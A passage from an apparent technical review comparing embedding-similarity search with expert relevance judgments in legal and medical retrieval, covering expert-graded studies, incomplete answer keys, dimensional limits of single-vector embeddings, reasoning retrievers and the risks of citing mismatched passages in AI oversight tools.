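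Relevance also depends on whose standard applies. In 1970, Foskett distinguished between relevance as a public matter, which the consensus of a field establishes, and "pertinence", which depends on one person's need. Whether a passage tells a reviewer anything new is a matter of pertinence, while whether a statute was in force on a given date is public, and a lawyer who gets it wrong can be corrected from the record.

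Lesk and Salton's data also supported the view that disagreement does not undermine comparisons between retrieval methods, since the same methods came out ahead whichever group's judgments they used. This is reassuring for researchers, who average over many queries, but less so for an overseer, who acts on the results of one. These studies are also more than fifty years old, and none tested experts who were checking conduct against rules.

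For an individual query, the clearest evidence of a mismatch between embedding similarity and expert relevance comes from passages that experts agree about. Two employment lawyers in Country A might disagree about whether glancing at a score counts as human review, and therefore about how useful a ruling on that point would be. But neither would accept Country B's act as the law of Country A, so a tool that ranks it first has failed by both lawyers' standards.

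## Studies in which experts graded the retrieved passages

Several research groups have asked lawyers, doctors or nurses to grade the passages returned by an embedding search. Others avoid the cost of grading by scoring the search against an existing record, usually the citations in court judgments. Results vary widely, with graders rejecting about 28% of the passages in one study and 78% in another. Much of this difference comes from what the graders counted as relevant. Studies that rely on citations count some good passages as errors.

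### Near-copies in a drafting tool for judges

*What the Scores Miss* (2026) makes the most direct claim that similarity scores and expert judgment diverge. It describes a prototype that helps UK judges draft their opinions. When a judge presses a key, the prototype uses the last 100 characters of the draft as a query and shows the most similar sentences from about 4,000 judgments of the UK Supreme Court and the Upper Tribunal, ranked by cosine similarity. It writes no text of its own. It is meant to find analogies, meaning sentences in which an earlier court reasoned in a way the judge could adapt.

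A single sentence carries little context, so the team tried four ways of adding information to each sentence before embedding it:

| Version | Text added to each sentence | Average similarity | Expert ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Its role in the judgment, such as facts or reasoning | 0.6489 | 3rd |
| V2 | Case name, year and judge | 0.6689 | 2nd |
| V3 | A summary of the whole case | 0.5751 | 4th |
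| V4 | Role, case name, year and judge | 0.6542 | 1st |

The team ran eight test texts through each version and graded the top ten suggestions for each text, for 320 grades in all. They had written the grading rubric with an expert in Irish and UK common law, who then reviewed and corrected their grades. Under the rubric, suggestions earned credit for legal analogy but not for shared wording.

Suggestions with a similarity of 0.85 or more were often near-verbatim copies of the test text. These copies may come from the judge's own earlier writing, a case the judge already has, or a famous passage that many courts have quoted. The paper acknowledges that in a common-law system, frequent quotation shows that a passage has authority. But a judge who sees the same passage ten times might conclude that ten courts reached the same view independently. The team has planned a study to test whether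 judges and law clerks recognise near-copies.

The paper's results support a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Average similarity ranks five of the six possible pairs among the four versions in the same order as the expert did. The exception is V2 and V4, whose averages differ by only 0.015. That comparison is uncertain, because adding different text to the sentences changes their embeddings and can shift all of a version's scores up or down. A developer who chose a version by average similarity would have picked the expert's second choice.

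Any serious divergence must therefore lie among the individual suggestions. The paper shows these as two rows of coloured cells per version, one for similarity and one for analogy, and reports that the suggestions with the highest similarity often have the lowest analogy grades. It gives neither a correlation coefficient nor a count of how many high-similarity suggestions were near-copies. The averages in the table are well below 0.85, so near-copies were probably a minority. The published results do not show whether similarity is a reasonable guide to analogy among the remaining suggestions or useless.

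The sample is also small. The 320 grades come from only eight texts, and the four versions searched the same judgments, so many suggestions probably recurred. One expert corrected grades that the team had already assigned, so there is no independent second set to compare them with. Because the rubric excluded surface overlap, a near-copy would necessarily get a low grade. The experiment does add the observation that near-copies often ranked first, where a judge would look first. Software can easily detect copied wording, and the paper recommends that tools do so and tell the user.

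### When a near-copy is the right result

A near-copy is a poor analogy, so the judges' drafting tool should hide it, but it can help a lawyer find where a rule was stated before. The Court of Justice of the European Union, for example, repeats set phrases from one judgment to the next. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that the court's paragraphs tend to quote or closely paraphrase the earlier paragraphs they cite.

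A dense retriever did fairly well at this task when experts graded its results on the same court's judgments. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) introduces a dataset of the court's citations to specific paragraphs and includes grades that Olsen and colleagues collected in 2023. Each query was a paragraph from a judgment. Two legal experts read the retriever's ten highest-ranked paragraphs for each query and decided whether each one contained the query's rule, either verbatim or in a different or expanded version. At least one expert said yes for 72% of the pairs of query and retrieved paragraph.

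The paragraphs that the experts rejected typically reported a party's arguments, described a country's domestic law or set out the facts of the case. Such paragraphs are easy to mistake for relevant ones. For example, a party's argument about what EU law requires can use almost the same words as the court's ruling but lacks the ruling's authority.

The two experts gave the same answer for 84% of the pairs. Rampisela and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures can't all describe the same set of answers, since 84% and 72% together imply a kappa of about 0.65. The percentages come from the 2023 project, and the kappa probably reflects a later way of combining the experts' answers. The 72% is therefore a rough figure, and it is too high for an overseer's purposes because the experts did not reject a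 paragraph when the law had since changed.

### Grades from doctors and nurses

The largest expert-graded study is in medicine, and its results are much worse. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from real patients and 100 modelled on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, MedCPT, a dense retriever designed for biomedicine, fetched 16 passages from a collection that included research papers, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Every question already had an expert-written answer. For the patients' questions, the original dataset's annotators had divided the answers into statements and labelled those essential to a correct answer. For the exam-style questions, GPT-4o did both. This gave 1,925 essential statements in all. Nine medical annotators then compared each passage with each essential statement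 for its question, and a passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one, even partially.

The experts judged only 22% of the retrieved passages relevant. The share was 28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam-style questions, which contain long case histories that may make retrieval less accurate. For 31% of all questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant.

Within the 16 passages, a higher rank was only a weak sign of relevance. The top passage was relevant for 37% of patients' questions, compared with 28% for the average passage in the set. For exam-style questions, the figures were 18% and 15%. The similarity scores were still useful for narrowing a huge collection down to a plausible shortlist, since a passage picked at random from the whole collection would almost never be relevant. But they did little to order the shortlist, which matters for a reviewer who reads only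 the first result.

Some of the retrieved passages were on the wrong topic. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Other passages were on topic but didn't answer the question. When a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, the language models that received the retrieved passages answered with the length of the flu season. Kim and colleagues attribute this to passages about flu trends in whole populations. Such passages would be useful to an epidemiologist, but the patient wanted to know when the symptoms would end.

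The 22% depends on a particular definition of relevance. A passage that contradicted an essential statement counted as irrelevant, although an overseer checking that statement would want to see it. A passage that supported only a helpful but non-essential detail also counted as irrelevant. For the exam-style questions, the result also depends on which statements GPT-4o chose as essential. The test was lenient about partial support, which included passages on a related theme that backed a statement only with outside knowledge. Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the low figure. Pairs of annotators who labelled the same sample of 1,280 comparisons reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.757, on a scale similar to kappa's.

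Nurses and other health researchers got a more favourable result on a task closer to oversight. In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2026) searched hospital staff's notes about women in labour for more examples of language that stigmatises or respects patients, to train software that detects both. The queries were 200 passages that human annotators had already assigned to a category, such as "difficult patient" or "questioning patient credibility". For each query, the search returned the five nearest passages from other notes. Four reviewers with expertise in nursing or qualitative research decided whether these belonged to the same category as the query, and the agreement between reviewers was 0.71, measured by kappa.

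Of the 93 passages with a similarity of at least 0.75, 64 (69%) belonged to the category. The researchers had set 70% as acceptable because reviewers can quickly remove a modest number of false matches. However, the 0.75 threshold excluded more than 900 of the 1,000 passages, and the share of correct passages varied by category. For "preferred language", 41 of 56 were correct. This category often depends on particular verbs that an encoder can detect, such as "endorses" or "states" in a note about a patient's symptom. Only 2 of 7 were correct for "difficult patient", and 3 of 9 for "marginalized identities".

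These last two counts are too small for a reliable percentage, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Whether a remark about a missed appointment stigmatises the patient depends on the writer's attitude, and two notes can describe the same event in similar words with different attitudes. Any tool that judges conduct by its resemblance to earlier cases, as Xiaohongshu's moderation system does, would have the same difficulty.

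### Relevant passages that count as errors

In the studies above, experts read the passages that the search returned. Most retrieval benchmarks instead use an answer key, a list of the correct passages for each query compiled in advance. Any retrieved passage missing from the key counts as an error, even if no one has ever read it with the query in mind. SciFact, a widely used test of scientific evidence, has 300 test claims, 5,183 documents and only 339 claim–document pairs marked as relevant. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) calls the remaining pairs "nonpositive" rather than "irrelevant" because many of them have never been judged.

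*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of having experts fill in such a key. It has 532 questions about Canadian law. A language model wrote the questions, each based on a real court decision, and law students and a paralegal answered them from case law. Dozens of decisions may deal with landlords who enter without notice, but an annotator needs only a few to write a sound answer. A search that finds different but equally good decisions gets no credit for them.

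The researchers asked their annotators to judge the decisions that the four best-scoring systems had returned for 30 of the questions. They then expanded the answer key to include every decision judged relevant, and recalculated the scores. Scores for nDCG, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top, rose substantially because many of the apparent errors had been relevant decisions.

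Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, fell for most of the systems because the experts had added decisions to the key. Suppose the key lists four decisions and a system has found two of them, so its recall is 50%. Experts then accept four more decisions, only one of which the system had found. It now has three out of eight, and its recall drops to 38% even though more of its results are relevant than the original key indicated.

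The ranking of the systems hardly changed. On each measure, only one pair swapped places, and those two had been about one point apart. Lesk and Salton's 1968 data had suggested the same. So an incomplete key can still show which of two systems is better, but it doesn't reliably show how often either one fails.

However, all four regraded systems relied on embeddings. No one regraded BM25's results, so relevant decisions that only BM25 found would still count as errors. Under the original key, the best of the 46 configurations that the researchers tested had an nDCG of 0.521 for the top ten results, compared with 0.163 for BM25. This difference is large enough that dense retrieval is probably better on these questions, but its true size is unknown.

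Some results were also still wrong after regrading. One question came from a person whose former partner kept entering their home, even after the police had been involved. Two of the systems returned a passage about police officers who entered a murder suspect's home without permission in 1991. Both the question and the passage involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the passage the police are the intruders instead of helping the resident. The passage concerns the limits of police powers, while the person asking wants to know how to keep someone out. Another system returned a case of violence between partners that didn't mention entering a home, and a lawyer could reject either passage without a fuller answer key.

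Annotators needed more than an hour per question to check the decisions from three systems. Zhao and colleagues had expected checking to take less time than writing the original answers, which had taken two to three hours for a batch of eight questions, or about 20 minutes each. Most large benchmarks use citations as their answer key because this kind of checking takes so long.

*UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) used citations from 64,284 UK judgments to test whether an encoder could find the paragraph that a judge had cited. Each query was the paragraph containing the citation, with the case reference removed, and the encoder searched 8,739 candidate paragraphs. Across 4,403 test queries, the best encoders without special training ranked the cited paragraph first for 40% of queries and in the top 50 for about 81%. After training on similar citations, the best encoder ranked it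 first for 54%.

The top result may still be relevant in some of the 60% of cases where it is not the cited paragraph. Some candidates come from the same judgment as the cited paragraph and may deal with the same issue, perhaps one paragraph earlier. A judge who cites one authority for a point doesn't need to cite every other paragraph that makes it. Premasiri and Ranasinghe acknowledge that uncited paragraphs may also be relevant.

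*LegalPincite* has both citations and expert grades for 69 of its queries, and together they show that a citation key can leave out most of what experts would accept. Both experts accepted 409 pairs of query and paragraph, but the court had cited the paragraph in only 78 of them. A researcher using citations alone would have counted the other 331, or 81%, as errors. That figure is probably near the high end, because this court repeats itself a great deal and any version of the same rule counted as relevant.

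An answer key can also contain irrelevant passages. Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) inspected two older datasets of Indian law for *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* and found many pairs in which the query and passage were unrelated. The pairs were generated automatically by matching the facts of Supreme Court cases with whatever the lawyers had cited. With such a key, a retriever loses points for leaving out useless passages. Butler and colleagues don't say how many pairs were bad, and they have an interest in finding fault with older datasets because their company's encoder ranks first on the benchmark they propose instead. The fault is plausible, though, because lawyers cite authorities for many purposes, including procedural points that a summary of the facts would never mention.

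### A distractor for two queries in three

*LegalPincite* reports that about 67% of its 69 queries had a "strong distractor", a non-relevant paragraph more similar to the query than any relevant one. The researchers measured similarity with ROUGE-L recall rather than embeddings, so this figure is not the failure rate of embedding search. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the query. If the query has 80 words and the longest shared sequence has 40, the score is 0.5.

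Three features of this comparison make a distractor likely. The formula doesn't penalize length, so a long paragraph has more chances to contain the query's words in order. Each query also had only a few relevant paragraphs and more than 471,000 others, so the most similar of the others will often score higher than the most similar relevant one, even if relevant paragraphs are far more similar on average. "Non-relevant" also included paragraphs that no one had judged. Rampisela and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing queries for which experts had already looked at some of the most similar paragraphs. But the experts saw only ten results per query, and in a court that reuses its own phrases, an unjudged paragraph with very similar wording may well state the same rule.

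The result is therefore evidence that matching word sequences isn't enough to identify the right paragraph. It doesn't show how often an embedding search would rank a distractor first. The expert grades in the same dataset are more informative on that question, and they are considerably more favourable to the retriever.

### How much of the gap is real

Incomplete answer keys account for a large part of the apparent failure in benchmarks based on citations, possibly most of it where courts repeat themselves. They cannot explain the results of studies in which experts read every retrieved passage. Those experts rejected roughly 28% of passages when the task was to find another statement of the same rule, 31% for hospital notes above a similarity threshold, and 78% when a passage had to support an essential part of a medical answer. The three figures come from different encoders, collections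 and graders, so the comparison is loose. Their order still makes sense, because two statements of one rule usually resemble each other, which makes similarity close to the definition of relevance for that task, while a patient's question and the medical fact that answers it may have little in common.

An oversight tool can face either kind of task. Finding the source of a quotation is like the first, and most of the passages an embedding search returns should be usable. Checking whether a claim is true, or whether a rule covers an unusual case, is more like the medical task, so developers should expect experts to reject many of the passages, perhaps most.

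Grading only the retrieved passages cannot show which useful passages the search missed. Kim and colleagues partly solved this problem by also counting how many of the statements needed for a correct answer the passages supported. The 16 passages together supported only 33% of those statements. Some of the missing support may not have been in the collection, but either way an overseer would have no retrieved passage to check the other two-thirds against.

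The legal studies probably also understate how often a passage would fail an overseer's stricter test of whether a rule applies. The experts in *LegalPincite* ignored later changes in the law, and Zhao and colleagues largely disregarded a decision's date and the rank of the court that made it. Under either approach, a ruling that no longer holds could count as a successful retrieval. None of these figures measure how often a search returned the law of the wrong country, an error that Mathur and colleagues noticed in their question-answering system for AI policy.

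## Whether better retrieval models would close the gap

According to one mathematical argument, no improvement in retrieval models will be enough to close the gap as long as each text gets a single embedding. If so, waiting for a better encoder won't solve the problem seen in the medical study, where experts rejected 78% of the passages, even though retrieval models are improving quickly.

### The argument from dimension

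The argument has four premises:

1. A dense retriever gives each passage one embedding, with a fixed number of dimensions, before any query arrives.
2. People with different tasks need different sets of passages from the same collection.
3. With a given number of dimensions, a retriever can return only a limited number of different sets.
4. In a large collection, the number of sets that people could reasonably ask for exceeds this limit.

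If all four are true, some reasonable queries must fail however well the developers train the encoder.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved the third premise. Their theorem, in the version they revised in March 2026, is about a retriever that can return every possible set of *k* passages from a collection of *n*. For each set, there must be a query that scores every passage in the set at least 2*γ* higher than every passage outside it. The number *γ* is called the margin. Without a margin, a tiny change to an embedding could change the results. If all embeddings have length 1, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

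$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The binomial coefficient in the numerator is the number of possible sets of *k* passages. For 1,000 passages and sets of 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, a number whose natural logarithm is 53.9. With a margin of 0.1, the denominator is log 11, or about 2.4. Dividing gives 22.5, so the retriever needs at least 23 dimensions.

The proof shows that the queries for two different sets cannot be close together. If passage A is only in the first set and passage B is only in the second, the first set's query scores A at least 2*γ* higher than B, and the second set's query scores B at least 2*γ* higher than A. Passage embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so both score differences are possible only if the queries are at least 2*γ* apart. Balls of radius *γ* around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball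 of radius 1 + *γ*. In *d* dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/*γ*)<sup>*d*</sup> times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many queries and, because every set needs its own query, at most that many sets.

A minimum of 23 dimensions is easy to meet, since the system that Karpukhin and colleagues built in 2020 already used 768. Even for a billion passages, the minimum for sets of 10 is only 81. The real requirement is probably higher. Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without text or an encoder, in which a program adjusted the embeddings directly until every pair of passages had a query that returned it. For 100 passages, this took more than 18 dimensions, while the theorem's minimum is 4. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimated that 768 dimensions would be too few beyond 1.7 million passages, and 4,096 would be too few beyond 250 million.

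### A simple test that encoders fail

Weller and colleagues then built a dataset called LIMIT to test real encoders. Its documents are short descriptions of invented people and what they like, and its queries have the form "who likes X?" Each of the 1,000 queries has exactly two correct documents. Together, the queries cover nearly every pair of 46 people, whose descriptions are mixed in with about 50,000 others.

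Most embedding models found fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. In a smaller version with 46 descriptions, no embedding model found all the correct ones even in its top 20. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt and answered every query correctly.

BM25 did so well because each query shared a word with its correct documents. When the researchers replaced the words for the liked things with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the Qwen3 encoders. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

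### Why dimension is probably not the obstacle

The small version of LIMIT also provides evidence against the argument. When a program adjusts the embeddings directly, 12 dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair of the 46 documents. The encoders that failed had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, far more than the task requires. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the encoders have other weaknesses.

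Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a retriever can have nearly the largest possible margin with a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. To return every set of *k* passages from a collection of *n* with a margin of that order, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is necessary and sufficient. For sets of 10, growing the collection from 1,000 passages to a million multiplies the requirement by only 2.5.

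They also showed that the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√*k*), which is 0.16 for sets of 10 and 0.05 for sets of 100. This undermines the most alarming figures from Weller and colleagues, who calculated that embeddings need at least hundreds of dimensions for sets of 100 passages and thousands for sets of 1,000. Those calculations assumed a margin of 0.1, which is impossible for such large sets in any number of dimensions. With a margin of 0.05, the minimum number of dimensions for sets of 100 from a million passages falls from 425 to about 335.

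This proves that good embeddings exist, but a model also has to learn them in training. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They took the passage embeddings from two existing encoders and calculated, for each query, an embedding that would retrieve its relevant passages as well as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal query embeddings found at least 95% of the relevant passages. Real query encoders rarely found more than 50% for new queries and often found less than 25%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder mostly memorised its training set. It found 98% of the relevant passages for its training queries but 24.5% for new queries on the same subjects.

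The 95% is less impressive than it seems because the calculation starts from the correct answer. In a space with 768 or 2,560 dimensions, some direction will pick out almost any handful of passages, even if they have nothing in common. The result shows that a suitable direction exists for the stored embeddings, but not that an encoder could produce it from the words of the query.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that this learning problem can be very hard. They constructed a task that a small neural network could perform perfectly. A learner using only aggregate statistics of its training data, as common training methods roughly do, would need exponentially many such statistics to beat random guessing, although a learner that examines individual examples can solve the task quickly. Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived, so the result doesn't show that legal search is hard in this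 way.

### What remains of the argument

The first three premises hold, but the fourth is weak. The theorem applies to a retriever that must be able to return every possible set of passages, including sets no one would want. Weller and colleagues reply that a query of the form "X or Y" can connect any two subjects, and that existing tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. One dataset has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant documents per query, which allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ sets, but it has only 3,357 queries. Still, lawyers usually look for passages that have something in common. Weller and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict which kinds of sets a retriever will miss, and that the theorem doesn't cover a retriever allowed some mistakes.

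The argument doesn't explain why Country A's statute ranked ninth in the invented example, because the geometry allows an encoder to rank it first.

A narrower version of this claim has better support. Legal rules often combine several conditions, each of which a case can meet in more than one way. For example, a rule might apply if an employer or agency makes a fully or partly automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out that a high similarity between two single embeddings can reflect overall relatedness while ignoring a local detail. In a legal case, that detail could decide whether the rule applies.

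The usual alternative is late interaction, the ColBERTv2 method of keeping an embedding for every word fragment. For each fragment of the query, it finds the most similar fragment of the passage, and then it averages these similarities:

$$S(Q,P)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\ \max_{p\in P}\ q\cdot p$$

A passage that fails to match one part of the query loses that part of its score. Weller and colleagues had suggested this scoring method as a way around the limit, but *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that they did not prove it works.

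*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for queries that combine conditions in this way, the number of dimensions needed with one embedding per text can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. With a set of embeddings per text, the total size needed grows only polynomially. However, the proof relies on enormous documents, each described by about 772 million yes-or-no attributes even with two conditions, so we can infer little from it about a statute with three conditions.

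Their experiment on ANDOR, a shopping benchmark with 50,000 products, is more relevant to practice. Many of the products meet all but a few of a query's conditions. After fine-tuning, late-interaction models still did about twice as well as models with one embedding per product. The gap remained in a model that had learned both methods together, so a difference in training probably doesn't explain it.

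The evidence from LIMIT is less clear. Wikum and colleagues found that a fine-tuned late-interaction model retrieved 99.8% of the correct documents for new queries, compared with 6.8% for a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder. Agarwal and colleagues, however, cite work in which fine-tuning closed much of the gap for single embeddings. Late interaction also needs far more storage, and it does not solve the problem of jurisdiction. Mathur and colleagues used it in their AI policy system, which still sometimes retrieved another country's law.

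### Lexical and dense search on legal texts

A simpler remedy is to return to matching words. Three legal test collections give conflicting results for this (all scores are out of 100):

| Collection | Queries | Measure | BM25 | Best with a general encoder | Best with a legal encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cases | Descriptions of disputes | Recall in the top 100 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 42.1 |
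| EU court decisions | Paragraphs from judgments | Recall in the top 5 | 63.6 | 61.3 | 68.6 |
| Canadian cases | Questions to a legal assistant | nDCG for the top 10 | 16.3 | 52.1 | 44.9 |

The Chinese results come from *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which searched about 55,000 documents. BM25 found more of the relevant cases than any other method in the top 50, 100 and 200 results. A legal encoder called ReaKase overtook it in longer lists, finding 84.5% of the relevant cases in the top 1,000 results, compared with 77.3% for BM25. BM25 was therefore better for a short list, and ReaKase for a long list that a reranker would sort.

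*Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* reports that, for the EU court, BM25 beat every encoder without special training on four of seven measures. BM25 was especially useful when only a small part of a long query matched the cited paragraph. One query discussed both inhuman treatment and an EU framework decision. Its citation concerned the framework decision, but four of the top five results from OpenAI's encoder Ada-v2 were about inhuman treatment. The paper acknowledges that its test favours word matching, because the court often copies the text it cites, which lawyers rarely do when they search.

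The Canadian questions are much less like the documents, since a person who types "Ex won't leave my house" uses few of the words that a judge would use. Zhao and colleagues found that basic dense retrieval also did better on questions written in a legal professional's style than on those in a layperson's. The difference narrowed when the system added a language model's draft answer to the query, probably because the draft contained legal terms. BM25 may also have suffered because it ranked whole decisions while the encoders ranked passages, and the encoders in this study were among the strongest available.

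The wording of the queries therefore probably explains much of the difference. The same tool may receive statutory phrases from compliance officers, which are closer to the queries in the EU case, and descriptions of problems from members of the public, which are closer to those in the Canadian case.

Hybrid search, which merges the results of dense retrieval and BM25, is meant to handle this. On the Canadian cases, it did worse on average than dense retrieval alone because BM25's poor results took up places in the merged list. Developers should therefore test each method separately on their users' real queries before combining them.

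Rewriting the query is another option. Tao and colleagues had a language model add legal terms and synonyms to the Chinese queries, following rules that another model had refined over hundreds of trials. With the best set of rules, BM25's recall in the top 1,000 rose from 77.3% to 82.3%, but its recall in the top 50 rose only from 38.3% to 39.7%.

### Legal encoders and longer embeddings

Training an encoder on the task helped considerably in the EU study. Without such training, a small encoder found 52.1% of the cited paragraphs in its top five results. This rose to 64.2% after training on the earliest 10% of the court's data, and to 67.3% with 80% of it. A developer who has a few thousand good examples may therefore get most of the benefit. But the encoder learned to find what this court would cite, so if the court cites passages that aren't useful or omits ones that are, the encoder would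 learn to do the same.

A general-purpose legal encoder is less certain to help. Zhao and colleagues found that Kanon 2, a legal encoder made by the company Isaacus, did slightly worse than general encoders on the Canadian cases. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested three encoders and two language models on 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They concluded that the choice of encoder affected the answers more than the choice of language model. Both authors work for Isaacus, which benefits from that conclusion. Both language models were also among the strongest of their time, which left less room for a difference between them.

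Longer embeddings help less than larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained encoders of many sizes with embeddings of different lengths. On web questions like those in the training data, performance improved sharply between 32 and 256 dimensions and very little beyond 1,024. An encoder with 41 million parameters and 256 dimensions beat one with 29 million parameters and about 8,000 dimensions.

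Longer embeddings usually helped on legal questions too, but the gains were erratic. These experiments mainly measured how well an encoder separated a relevant passage from 256 random ones. Random passages are rarely distractors, so even a steady gain on this measure might not help an encoder reject passages about the wrong country's law.

### Models that reason before searching

BRIGHT tests whether a retriever can find documents that are connected to a query by inference. *QReason* (2026) describes its 1,384 queries, which cover fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. To find the right document for a mathematics problem, for example, a system may have to recognise which theorem applies. These are the average nDCG scores for the top 10 results:

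| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | General encoder | 14.0 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 14.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | Encoder trained on reasoning queries | 24.4 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B | Encoder trained on reasoning queries | 28.9 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B with GPT-4 | GPT-4 expands the query first | 32.1 |
| AURA | The retriever reasons before searching | 34.7 |
| RARG+ with GPT-5.4-mini | A language model searches repeatedly | 53.4 |

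The first score comes from *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026), and the next three from *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026). *Learning When to Think* (2026) introduces AURA and also reports the result for GPT-4's expanded queries. The last score is from *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), in which a rival search agent scored nearly as high, at 52.9. The papers used different test procedures, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the rise from 14 to 53 is too large to be explained that way.

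Better models are therefore closing part of the gap. In the invented example, a system that reasons before it searches could connect a lost job opportunity with a "serious effect". But BRIGHT doesn't include a test like this for statutes, so the size of the gain for legal search is unknown.

Some searches remain very hard even for these systems, including one that matters directly for AI oversight. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested searches for documents that show a pattern without mentioning it. In one task, an auditor searches 507,729 conversations between people and chatbots for a particular kind of failure, such as a chatbot breaking a formatting rule several turns after the user set it, without either of them remarking on it.

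The best encoder scored 9.7 out of 100 on this task, and a GPT-5.2 agent that searched in four rounds scored 11.3. The researchers then added all the relevant conversations to a pool of several hundred candidates and had GPT-5.2 rerank the pool, which raised the score to 43.1. GPT-5.2 could often recognise a failure when it read the conversation, but the search rarely found the right conversations. Other OpenAI models had created the answer key, so GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage. A second task avoids this problem because each query has one known target, a passage from a US congressional hearing. The agent ranked the target in its top ten for 18.5% of queries. The reranker did so for 95.7%, but only because the researchers had made sure the target was among its candidates.

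These results suggest that a reranker can give an overseer only limited help. On the Canadian cases, too, reranking helped only some combinations of encoder and passage length.

When overseers know in advance what they are looking for, they can avoid the search problem by having a model read every document once. Tchuindjo and colleagues built their answer key this way. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, read all the conversations and flagged 14,743 for possible errors. This approach would not work for questions that arise only after the reading is finished.

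### What the query leaves out

More capable models can make inferences that weaker ones miss, but some failures occur because the query leaves out a necessary fact. Suppose that reviewers in Country A and Country B enter the same query, asking whether an employer may reject job applicants by automated scoring, without naming a country. Both queries have the same embedding and get the same ranking. If half of such queries come from each country, no retriever can put the right law first more than half the time.

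A query may also leave out the relevant date or the reviewer's purpose, so it may not show whether the reviewer needs a repealed rule or the current one, or whether a near-copy would be useful. A search agent could ask the reviewer or look up the employer's country in the case file, but an encoder that receives only the query can't do either.

This problem can go unnoticed when benchmark queries include facts that real users leave out. Zhao and colleagues, for example, put the user's province at the start of their queries.

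Sometimes the collection contains the missing fact. In the invented example, the query named its country but the passage from Country B's act did not. Developers can fix this by storing the country and dates in force with every passage and filtering on them before ranking. The filter should use the date of the conduct under review, not the date of the search. Exceptions in distant paragraphs need a different remedy, such as a search that follows links between provisions.

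Filtering on such conditions is safer than writing them into the query, because encoders respond weakly to instructions. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* also includes results on FollowIR, a benchmark that changes the stated conditions for relevance and measures whether the ranking changes accordingly. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means no response, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 7.2, and two other general encoders scored slightly below zero.

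A purpose is harder to store in a database field, so the tool has to pass it to the model as an instruction. Newer retrievers may handle such instructions better. The training method in *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), for instance, starts every query with a description of the kind of match to look for.

Developers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by giving an expert exactly what the model received. An employment lawyer who had only the reviewer's question and the paragraph from Country B's act, without the act's title page, would have no reason to reject the paragraph, and a better encoder would have no more information than the lawyer.

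## What mismatched passages do to grounded claims

Like a lawyer who saw only the paragraph from Country B's act, someone reading an AI-written answer that cites it has little reason to object, and will probably accept the answer through three inferences. Each can fail on its own:

- *The search returned the passage, so it is relevant.* This fails if the passage is Country B's act, which has no force in Country A.
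- *The passage is relevant, so it supports the claim.* This fails if the passage is a ruling by a court in Country A against an employer that had notified its applicants. The ruling is relevant because it refutes the claim.
- *The passage supports the claim, so the claim is true.* This fails if the passage comes from a law firm's guide to Country A's employment law, and the guide's author overlooked the data-protection statute. The guide does state that notice is enough, but the guide is wrong.

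Many automatic checks compare an answer only with the retrieved passages. They can flag the ruling, which contradicts the answer, but not the foreign act or the mistaken guide, which both match it.

### Faithfulness and correctness

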